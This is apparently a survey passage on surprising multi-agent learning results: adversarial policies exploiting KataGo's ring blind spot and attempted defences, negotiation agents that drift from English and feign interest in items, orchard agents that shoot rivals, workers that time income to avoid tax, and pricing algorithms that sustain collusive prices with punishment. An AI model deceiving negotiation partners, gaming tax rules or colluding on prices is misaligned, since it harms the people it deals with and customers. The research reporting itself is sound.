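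The team's first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It held one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board. KataGo estimated that it was ahead by about 135 points on average, and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no credit for areas that still contained enemy stones, so it lost. Training the adversary used only 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The strategy stopped working once KataGo searched at least 32 positions per move. The team also blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result.

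When the team repeated the training against this protected version, it obtained an adversary with a different and much more effective strategy. A game that the team's Go expert analysed move by move shows how it works:

1. By move 10, the adversary has played so poorly that KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90 per cent.
2. From move 20, the adversary builds a small square of four stones in one part of the board. By normal standards the stones are dead, and KataGo's stones come to surround them.
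3. From move 74, the adversary slowly encircles the surrounding stones from outside. KataGo's group now forms a ring, with enemy stones both inside and outside it.
4. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with an obvious move, but it plays elsewhere. After that, the ring can't escape.
5. KataGo loses the ring and with it the game.

In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

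David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that information about liberties may pass from stone to stone around the ring without the network detecting that it has returned to its start. The network would then count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate the group's safety. This is a hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues confirmed that the ring shape matters. In a position from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This altered the score by at most one point and left the best next move the same, yet KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.

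The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. More search helps KataGo find more of the saving moves, but the adversary had adapted to search during training. In a sample of the adversary's wins at 10 million visits, KataGo made the decisive mistake about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six in games between an earlier adversary and a KataGo with far less search. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in each of five positions from lost games, and it failed every time.

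The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it generally plays badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it had a beginner's rating.

People can use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest program then playing on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a professional lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several leading Go programs with the same trap. The adversary won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves when it played them, whereas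 a person could adapt the idea to each program.

### Defences and new attacks

The remedy is to capture the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. This is easy to explain to a human player, but researchers have found it much harder to train into a program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against each one.

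KataGo's developers built the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with a ring. Within months the original adversary almost never won. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against a defended network from May 2023, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found more weaknesses in a network from December 2023, including one that didn't involve rings. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and the adversary's dead group comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

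KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from a new ring attack to the training games. By May 2024, the gift adversary won none of 200 games, and the ring adversary's win rate had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent. The researchers then trained another ring adversary, which beat the updated network in most games.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against more than 95 per cent of the time, but it still lost to new ones. The defence also weakened its ordinary play, and the network from before this training won 66 per cent of games against it. All nine adversaries used rings, varying mainly in the size and position of the ring and of the stones inside. Unlike in hide-and-seek, mutual adaptation produced variations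 on one strategy rather than a series of new ones.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might lead it to judge groups locally, in a way that fails on large ones. The researchers trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but could also be beaten with rings. Even the original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

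| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games once its opponent had 4,096 visits. Every program also learned to resist a fixed attack with fairly little computing, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work. But producing the attacks in their arms race took 18 times as much computing as the defence.

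The successful attacks are also less varied than one would expect from their names. In an online discussion, *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer noted that the separately trained attack and the one on the transformer are both still attacks on rings. Most of the evidence therefore concerns one persistent weakness.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo released larger and stronger networks starting that month, but the team left them out because they would have required changes to its software. Later release notes, mirrored in NewReleases' *lightvector/KataGo v1.16.5*, mention experimental support for training transformers. The earlier transformer result gives little reason to expect that this alone will remove the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two types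 of network, and Tseng and colleagues report that this hybrid was also vulnerable, though more robust against rings.

More recent research has studied other games and attacks that need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent plays badly and does not require training an adversary. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in small poker games and other settings by removing some of their available actions. In one family of poker games, carefully chosen removals did up to 4.8 times as much damage as random ones, and the agents did not recover with more training. KataGo's opponents cannot remove its actions, so this is evidence that self-play agents are brittle in general, not that they share KataGo's weakness.

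### Unfamiliar input or interaction

Rings are very rare in normal Go, so KataGo's defeats could be ordinary failures on unfamiliar input. KataGo also misjudges rings that a person sets up by hand, with no adversary involved. Because KataGo doesn't adapt during the attack, the adversary resembles the lone program that found the bugs in Q\*bert more than it resembles the hide-and-seek players.

Strange moves alone, however, are not enough to beat KataGo reliably. Wang and colleagues tried several simple scripted opponents, including one that played at random around the edge of the board. Playing white, it won 45 per cent of games against KataGo without search, but no scripted opponent did well once KataGo used even four visits per move. An adversary also can't place KataGo's stones, so it has to play moves that lead KataGo to build the ring itself and then misjudge the resulting position.

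Self-play during KataGo's original training may also explain why the weakness survived. Tseng and colleagues consider it the most likely remaining cause, now that convolutional networks have been ruled out as the sole one. If two copies of a program both overrate rings, neither has much reason to attack one, so the ring survives and the result of the game seems to confirm that it was safe.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found a similar problem in Connect Four and Chomp, two games simple enough to check against perfect play. In some self-play games, a player in a losing position won because its opponent, a copy of itself, made a mistake, and the network then learned from the misleading result. The paper warns against extending its findings beyond these two games.

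Self-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By May 2024, KataGo had been training on ring positions for almost a year and a half, and it still lost to opponents that used slightly different rings. It seems to have learned mainly the particular shapes in its training games rather than the general rule, which a beginner can learn from a short explanation. Self-play probably left rings largely unexplored, and the network then generalised poorly from the examples it received.

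### What the researchers expected

In every attack, the researchers were looking for weaknesses, so one can object, with some justification, that they expected to win and only failed to predict how. Wang and colleagues write that KataGo was bound to have weak spots because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. A hand-made board position that KataGo misplayed had helped inspire their project. After they blocked the passing trick, they ran the same search again.

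But they were not confident of finding a way to win reliably with little compute. They chose KataGo because they thought it would be unusually hard to exploit, and there were theoretical reasons to think so. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go leaves an opponent nothing to exploit. Other researchers had argued that players of such games become easier to rank as they improve, so a program far stronger than professionals should not lose to one that beginners can beat. Gleave and colleagues make a similar point about the simulated fighters. They concede that a purpose-trained adversary's success may look unsurprising, but point out that self-play was supposed to have made the victims robust.

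Wang and colleagues did not know that Go programs misjudge rings of stones until their adversary learned to exploit this weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited it.

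## Simulated bargaining, harvesting and taxation

In mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, whereas in Go and wrestling one player's gain is the other's loss. Two people dividing a pile of goods, for example, both lose if they fail to agree, but each wants the larger share. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers trained agents in a negotiation, in a shared orchard and in a small economy with an income tax. Economists had long studied bargaining, shared resources and taxation, so comparing the results with their theories helps show which were new.

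### Bargaining in English

In *Deal or No Deal* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, mainly at Facebook's AI research laboratory, set out to train agents that could negotiate with people in ordinary English. In the paper's game, two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and exchange messages about how to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pile is worth 10 points to each. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both score 10. Once a player signals a deal, each separately states the agreed division. If the two statements differ, or the players give up after ten turns, both score nothing.

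The team collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. The imitator wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so the team tried two ways of making it bargain harder. One was reinforcement learning, in which an agent that started as the imitator negotiated with a frozen copy of it and learned from its own scores. The other was look-ahead, in which the agent drafted ten candidate messages at each turn, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the highest average score.

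When both agents learned, their messages drifted away from English, so the team froze the partner. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that the program did not reward agents for speaking as a person normally would, according to WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017). The score depended only on the final division, so agents could reach a deal just as well if one repeated a word and the other learned to read the repetition as a number. Fortune (2026) translates "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer in which the speaker takes three items and the partner gets the rest.

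When both agents learn, each learns from the other's odd wording, and nothing keeps their messages close to English. A frozen partner has learned only from human messages, so an agent that writes gibberish to it risks a mismatched deal and a score of zero. The team also trained the agent on human dialogues once after every four reinforcement learning updates. The agent still drifted a little. Its perplexity on human messages, a measure of how badly it predicts them, was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for the imitator. Lewis and colleagues caution that the gap may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

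### The "secret language" story

The story that made the drift famous, in which researchers shut down a dangerous secret language, is implausible from the dates alone. According to a timeline by the fact-checking site BOOM, Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017 and the paper followed on 16 June. The paper mentions the drift in one sentence, to explain why the partner was frozen. Facebook also released the code with its announcement, which it would have been unlikely to do if it feared the program.

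On 14 July, the website Co.Design asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they can't understand, and published an exchange between two agents named Bob and Alice. The alarm peaked at the end of the month. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) reports that the Sun asked whether machines were taking over and that an Australian television channel referred to an "artificial intelligence emergency". The supposed emergency measure had been published six weeks earlier.

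The story is partly true, since the team did stop training the two agents together. But Fortune reports that it did so because it wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and that the research continued. Private codes weren't new to the field either. Lewis and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which agents invented languages through reinforcement learning. They write that they "found" the drift in training, but don't say whether they had expected it.

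### Stubbornness and feigned interest

Against the frozen imitator, reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score from 5.4 to 7.1, and adding look-ahead raised it to 8.3. The results against people, few of whom seemed to realise that they were talking to a machine, were less impressive:

| Agent | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
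| Imitator | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With look-ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

These averages count a failed negotiation as zero. When they reached a deal, the agent with both methods averaged 8.0 points to its human partners' 7.1, but more than two in five negotiations failed. The agent tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the imitator, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

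Another habit was to begin a message with "I agree" and then make a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came near the end, and partners rarely kept bargaining after them, so the simulated partner learned to treat them as the end of the negotiation. Real people found the habit frustrating. Both habits resemble adversarial policies that beat one frozen opponent but fail against others, although here nobody was trying to find the opponent's weaknesses.

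Feigned interest was the result that attracted the most attention among researchers. In one negotiation, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each, and four books and a ball at nothing. It first offered the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, the agent asked for only the hats. The person accepted and scored 6, while the agent scored the maximum of 10. Because the agent had first asked for the books, giving them up looked like a compromise, even though they were worth nothing to it.

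Look-ahead helps to explain how the agent can come to choose such a message. People in the training data were generally honest, so a model that only imitated them would rarely make a false demand. But if the simulated partner tends to concede more after a false demand, that candidate message gets the highest average score and the agent sends it, without needing any rule about lying.

Lewis and colleagues write that their agents "learnt to deceive" without explicit human design. The reward had no term for deception, but some of the thousands of human dialogues may well have contained examples of the tactic. AFP's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) quotes the researchers as calling it one "that people use regularly". An agent could also produce the same transcript by asking for nearly everything and then retreating to what it values most, without estimating what the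 other side believes. The team reports "numerous cases" but gives no count and no test that would distinguish deception from this simpler strategy.

It is also unclear whether the team expected deception. The researchers told AFP that the bot had "discovered" it, but in describing look-ahead in the paper, they wrote that a deceptive message might be unlikely under imitation and still earn a high reward. This shows that they understood the incentive by the time they wrote the paper, but it does not show that they understood it before the run.

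### Harvesting a shared orchard

Fisheries, pastures and groundwater replenish only if enough is left. A fisher who takes one more fish keeps the whole fish, while everyone shares the loss from the smaller stock. Standard game theory therefore predicts that self-interested users will take too much, which is known as the tragedy of the commons. In practice, some communities avoid it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) examines what groups of learning agents do when they share such a resource.

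Their agents move around a grid and earn rewards by collecting apples. The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within a radius of two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

If five apples surround an empty spot, picking three of them makes the next apple there take ten times as long to appear, and picking all five stops growth there until a neighbouring apple returns. If agents strip a whole patch, it stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. The beam affects the rewards of the shooter and the target only through the apples each misses.

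Each agent learned separately, using Q-learning with a neural network. When Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, it learned to harvest sustainably, so a weak learning method would not fully explain a group's failure to do the same.

With many agents on a larger map, training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 games, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random and picking any apples they came across, which left enough for the apples to grow back. They soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit.

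As the agents all got better at finding dense patches of apples, they were eating every apple by about the middle of each game, and the orchard collapsed. At the low point, they were all worse off than when they had acted at random, collecting less than half as many apples.

From about game 1,500 the harvest began to recover, and it eventually slightly exceeded its original level. The agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam, not to harvest with restraint. They did this at first over the last few apples and later even when apples were fairly plentiful. Each hit took a harvester out of the game for 25 steps, so fewer agents were picking at any one time and the trees could regrow. When the team disabled the beam, the agents frequently exhausted the orchard before the game ended.

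Shooting saved the orchard only as a side effect, and the agents shot more than was good for the group. The team showed this with a Schelling diagram, which plots what a player earns from each of two choices against how many others make each choice. Late in training, a policy that used the beam earned more than one that didn't, however many others used it, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to shoot. But the average harvest was highest when seven players didn't shoot.

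### Territory and inequality

Economists had also predicted that owners who can keep others out of a resource will look after it, because only they benefit from its future growth. Perolat and colleagues tested this by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to hold a small territory, drive others away and keep a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map and earned less.

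When all twelve agents had the beam and the map had walled regions with a single entrance each, whichever agent first learned to guard a region took a large share of the apples. Its rivals eventually caught up on one such map, but never did on another where one region grew apples faster than the others. The early learner had no such advantage on maps where the regions had more entrances or no walls.

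Exclusion was therefore a confirmed prediction. Lobster fishers defend territories, and people in earlier laboratory versions of the game had also divided the resource among themselves. The recovery through mutual shooting is more likely to have been unpredicted. Perolat and colleagues write that they had not assumed this outcome, which is a weaker claim than saying it surprised them.

Three of the researchers had already studied fighting between agents. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, published a few months earlier, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to gather apples and explicitly tested whether scarcity would lead to conflict, and found that it did. Agents used their beams more when apples returned slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

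In that earlier game, though, apples grew back after a fixed time no matter how many remained, so shooting a rival left more apples for the shooter but could not save the supply. Under the new growth rule, aggression could also conserve the resource.

Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking fruit. In a second game, where two wolves earned more by catching prey together, larger networks made agents more cooperative, since hunting as a pair was the harder skill. Agents with larger networks favoured the more difficult behaviour in both games, and a designer could not have predicted from the payoffs alone whether they would become more aggressive or more cooperative. Both games reduced at least some of the time to a prisoner's dilemma, which the two sellers also faced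 in a single round of pricing.

Training agents on older versions of these games took a great deal of computing power. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) made such experiments easier to repeat by rebuilding a set of the games with software designed for fast numerical computing. They also used Schelling diagrams to check that each game puts individual interests in conflict with collective ones, instead of inferring this from how trained agents behave.

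### Workers and a tax planner

Governments can change the rules as people adapt to them. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates an economy in which both the workers and the planner that sets their taxes learn. Four workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The same house earns the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker's reward rises with its coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with the effort it has put in.

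A game has ten tax periods of 100 steps each. At the start of every period, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, which is the rate on the part of a worker's income that falls within that bracket. At the end of the period, the simulation collects the tax and shares it equally among the workers. The planner's objective is

equality × productivity

where productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, if one worker owns everything, to 1, if all own the same.

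Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable because each must adapt to the other's changing behaviour. The team therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes with a maximum rate of 10 per cent and gradually raised the limit to 100 per cent.

Without instructions to specialise, the less skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled bought them and built houses. Workers also learned to alternate between periods of high and low income, which lowered their total tax.

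### Why uneven incomes can pay

Alternating between high and low incomes saves tax only if the tax rate falls at some point as income rises. Under a progressive schedule, where the rate rises with each bracket, alternating increases the total tax. The simulation's brackets begin at 0, 9.7, 39.475, 84.2, 160.725, 204.1 and 510.3 coins. One schedule the team tested used US federal rates of 10, 12, 22, 24, 32, 35 and 37 per cent.

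Suppose a worker earns 320 coins over two periods, either as 160 and 160 or as 20 and 300. At the US rates, the tax on 160 is about 32.6, so a steady worker pays 65.1 in total. The tax on 20 is about 2.2 and on 300 about 80.2, so a worker who alternates pays 82.4. The alternating worker pays more because some of the 300 coins are taxed at 32 and 35 per cent, and the lower tax in the other period doesn't make up for it.

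The planner's learned schedule had a different shape. In the 2021 version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) report that it set the highest average rates between about 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the neighbouring ranges, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. As an illustration with made-up rates, suppose the tax is 60 per cent between 39.475 and 160.725 coins and 20 per cent everywhere else. This amounts to 20 per cent of all income plus another 40 per cent of whatever falls in the middle range:

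Tax on 160: 0.2 × 160 + 0.4 × 120.525 = 80.2

Tax on 20: 0.2 × 20 = 4

Tax on 300: 0.2 × 300 + 0.4 × 121.25 = 108.5

| Schedule | 160 and 160 | 20 and 300 | Effect of alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rates | 65.1 | 82.4 | Costs 17.3 coins |
| Higher rate in the middle | 160.4 | 112.5 | Saves 47.9 coins |

The steady worker's income passes through the high-tax middle range twice, and the alternating worker's only once. Because the four workers share the revenue equally, a worker who avoids tax also reduces its own payment by a quarter of the amount avoided. The net saving in the example is therefore about 36 coins, if the other workers' incomes stay the same.

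The rules also make alternating easy. Income is the change in a worker's coins during a tax period, so a worker can gather or buy materials late in one period and build in the next. A period of low income does little harm in itself, because the reward depends on accumulated coins and workers don't have to eat or pay rent. Workers can also observe the current tax rates and how much of the period has passed.

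The results match the arithmetic. Workers alternated between high and low incomes under the planner's schedule and under one based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez schedule mostly set lower rates for higher incomes in this economy. In 2021 Zheng and colleagues reported no such alternation under the US schedule.

### A planner that allows for avoidance

The Saez formula calculates the best tax rates for a single-period economy from the distribution of incomes and how strongly income responds to tax. Workers in such an economy can't shift income between periods. In a one-period simulation, the learned planner set nearly the same rates as the formula. In the longer simulation, the planner beat the formula on equality times productivity by 16 per cent in the 2020 version. In the 2021 version, it did so by 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten.

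The planner's own tax schedule still encouraged the avoidance. The planner learned from the incomes that workers reported after adjusting to the tax, so it could find rates that did well even though workers were timing their income.

It could also respond to effects that the formula leaves out. For example, when the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled worker built less and bought fewer materials, so the price of wood and stone fell. This reduced the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who never earned enough to pay that rate themselves. However, the schedules are hard to interpret, and Zheng and colleagues write that they cannot be explained intuitively in economies this complex.

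Tax gaming was unscripted, since the reward had no term for tax, but neither version reports that it surprised the researchers. In 2021 they listed it with specialisation as behaviour that fits "economic intuition", and treated it as evidence that the simulation was realistic. They also argue that working out such strategies by theory would be prohibitively complex. That may be true of a full solution with trade and changing rates, but anyone who had seen the tax schedule could have calculated the incentive to alternate in a few lines of arithmetic.

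Other researchers later used a language model as the planner. In *TaxAgent* (2025), this planner produced the best social outcome of four tax systems in a simulation, again ahead of Saez's formula, by increasing equality with little loss of productivity.

Zheng and colleagues also had people play the workers for real money, in games of four. They removed trading, because every interface they tried was too awkward, and fixed the planner's tax schedule. The schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity. Unlike the learned workers, the human players blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and some trapped their rivals in corners. The team attributes this partly to the lack of trading, since learned workers could profit by selling to their rivals and would have wasted time building houses to shut them out.

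## Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated can only set a price, whereas workers in the tax simulation could gather, trade and build. The sellers learn by Q-learning, which the team chose partly because it has few settings and economists can interpret them. At any point in a session, the researchers can also look up what each seller would charge in every possible situation, so they could study how the sellers kept prices high as well as how high the prices were.

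### The market and the profit gain

In the baseline market, two sellers offer similar but not identical products. Both set their prices at the same time in every period, and each customer buys one of the products or neither. The share of customers who buy product i is

qᵢ = e^((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

where pᵢ is the product's price, aᵢ its quality and a₀ the appeal of buying neither. The parameter μ measures how different the two products are to customers. When μ is small, a slight difference in price moves many customers, and as it approaches zero, everyone buys the cheaper product. Economists call this logit demand and have fitted it to many real industries. A seller's profit is (pᵢ − cᵢ)qᵢ, where cᵢ is the cost of one unit.

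The baseline has a cost of 1, a quality of 2 for both products, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25. With these values, both sellers charge about 1.47 in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

Q-learning needs a finite list of actions, so the team gave each seller 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the equilibrium price to slightly above the monopoly price. In the baseline, they run from 1.43 to 1.97 in steps of about 0.04. The team didn't give the sellers the demand formula or indicate which of the 15 prices is the competitive one.

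To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues use a measure called the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − equilibrium profit)

It is 0 if the sellers earn what they would at the one-shot equilibrium and 1, or 100 per cent, if they earn as much as a monopolist. The table places three prices on this scale. The middle row shows the most common price in sessions where both sellers ended up charging the same.

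| Price charged by both | Customers per seller | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (equilibrium) | 47% | 0.223 | 0% |
| 1.78 (learned) | 42% | 0.322 | 87% |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 36% | 0.338 | 100% |

The learned price is only two thirds of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price, but it earns sellers 87 per cent of the extra profit they would make at the monopoly price. This is because a further increase close to the monopoly price loses almost as much in sales as it adds in margin. Customers still lose a good deal, since the sellers' mark-up over cost rises from 47 to 78 per cent and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6 to 17 per cent.

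### How a seller learns

Each seller's memory holds only the two sellers' prices from the previous period. Each seller can choose among 15 prices, so there are 225 possible pairs, which are the states of the game. For each state, the seller stores 15 numbers, one for each price it could charge next, which makes a table of 3,375 entries. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the discounted profit from charging that price in that state and making the best known choices afterwards.

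After every period, the seller updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state (the pair of prices from the previous period), a is the price the seller has just charged, and π is the profit it earned. The new state, s′, is the pair of prices both sellers have just charged. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest of the table's 15 values for s′, one for each price a′ the seller could charge next. The discount factor δ is 0.95 in the baseline. The learning rate α sets how far the new information moves the old estimate, and is 0.15 in the team's main experiment.

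Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the previous period, and one now tries 1.62, the most profitable price cut on the list. Its table puts the value of this cut at 6.20 and the value of staying at 1.78 at 6.10, so undercutting looks like the better choice. The cut earns 0.354 in this period, compared with 0.322 for staying. But suppose the highest value in the table for the new state is only 5.90, because the rival has usually charged a low price after such a cut. The update is then

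0.85 × 6.20 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 5.90) = 6.164

The value of undercutting falls even though the cut raised the seller's profit. If nothing else changed, three more such trials would lower that value to about 6.08. Staying would then have the higher value, so the seller would normally keep its price at 1.78. The Q-values in this example are invented, but the profits follow from the demand formula.

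A seller that always chose the price with the highest value would never find out about the others. In period t, each seller therefore picks a price at random with probability

εₜ = e^(−βt)

and otherwise charges the price with the highest value. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so every choice is random at the start, about half are random after 173,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. Random choices alone update each entry about 20 times on average.

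Exploration has to fade before the sellers can learn to collude. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) explains that while a rival still sets prices mostly at random, its next price hardly depends on what the seller did, so the seller can't learn that undercutting leads to retaliation.

### What the sellers charged

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. They treated a session as finished when neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods, which happened in nearly all sessions. The average profit gain ranged from about 70 to 90 per cent across the combinations and was 85 per cent in the main experiment, which the team examined in more detail.

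In 28 per cent of sessions in the main experiment, both sellers charged the same constant price, which ranged from 1.62 to 1.97 across sessions. In another 37 per cent, each seller's price was constant but the two prices differed. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two levels.

To check whether the high prices came from poor learning, the team held each seller's final rule fixed and calculated the other seller's most profitable reply. In about half the sessions, both sellers were charging the most profitable price in the states they reached, so their rules formed a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. On average, sellers gave up only about 0.2 per cent of the profit they could have earned. They did worse in states they rarely visited, and very few sessions were in equilibrium across all states.

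The team also removed the conditions that theory requires for collusion. A seller with no memory can't respond to a price cut, and one with a discount factor of 0 gives no weight to future profits, so a later response can't deter it. Without memory, the profit gain was only slightly above the 12 per cent or so that competitive sellers would show if they settled on the next price above equilibrium, since the exact equilibrium price is not on the price list.

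The profit gain fell with the discount factor, reaching 16 per cent at δ = 0.35. This is roughly what theory predicts, since even the threat of permanent low prices can't sustain the monopoly price in this market below a discount factor of about 0.4. But the profit gain rose slightly when Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor further. They call this "perhaps surprising" and suggest that a lower discount factor also gives new information more weight in each update, which can disrupt learning while the sellers are still exploring widely.

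### A forced price cut

After a session had finished, the team forced one seller to cut its price for a single period to find out what kept the sellers from undercutting each other. The other seller followed its learned rule throughout, and the first went back to its own in the next period.

The table shows a typical case in which both sellers had been charging 1.78 and the forced price was 1.58. The period 2 prices are averages over sessions, and the profits are calculated from the prices using the demand formula.

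| Period | Price of the forced seller | Price of its rival | Profit of the forced seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.353 |
| 2 | about 1.55 | about 1.54 | about 0.25 |
| Next few periods | Rising gradually | Rising gradually | Recovering |
| After 5 to 7 periods, in most cases | Back to the old level | Back to the old level | 0.322 |

In period 1, the forced seller gains about 0.03 while its rival's profit drops by a third. In period 2, the rival cuts its price by 13 per cent, and the forced seller earns about 0.07 less than its usual profit, a loss more than twice its earlier gain. Prices still stay above the equilibrium level of 1.47. Over the whole episode, the forced seller loses about 3 per cent of its discounted profits. At a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted total is 20 times the profit of one period, so the loss is about three fifths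 of one period's profit.

The team repeated the test for every possible price cut. A cut to the price that earned most in the short run was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and other cuts were unprofitable in nearly all cases. The size of the cut made little difference to the response. After a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54, and the forced seller, following its own rule again, lowered its price to about 1.55, before both prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not behave this way, and they interpret the drop as punishment, though other researchers dispute this.

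Two further results support their interpretation. Across the 10,000 combinations of settings, the profit gain tended to be higher where the rival responded more harshly, with a correlation of 0.76. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices also returned to the old level from every one of the 225 starting states.

The low prices were always temporary, unlike the threat of permanently low prices that economists often use to explain collusion. The team attributes this to exploration, during which a seller will sooner or later cut its price by accident. If the response were permanent, both sellers would be stuck at low prices until another accident freed them. Rules that allow prices to recover are therefore more likely to survive the learning period.

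### More sellers and unequal costs

In theory, collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows, and the results were consistent with this. But collusion declined gradually, and some of the decline was probably due to slower learning, because each new seller multiplies the size of the table.

| Sellers | Entries in each seller's table | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 85% |
| 3 | about 50,000 | 64% |
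| 4 | over 750,000 | 56% |

With three sellers and settings that allowed more exploration, the profit gain rose to nearly 75 per cent. In older laboratory experiments, people often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in groups of four or more. In some newer experiments, however, groups of three or four people did about as well as the algorithms.

Unequal costs should also make collusion harder, because sellers have to settle how to divide the extra profit as well as how high to set prices. Yet the profit gain fell only to 76 per cent when the second seller's cost was half the first's, and to 71 per cent when it was a quarter. The less efficient seller got a disproportionate share of the benefit, which partly explains why the total gain fell. The sellers would earn the most together if the lower-cost one sold more and the other sold less, but they have no way to compensate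 the one that would lose sales.

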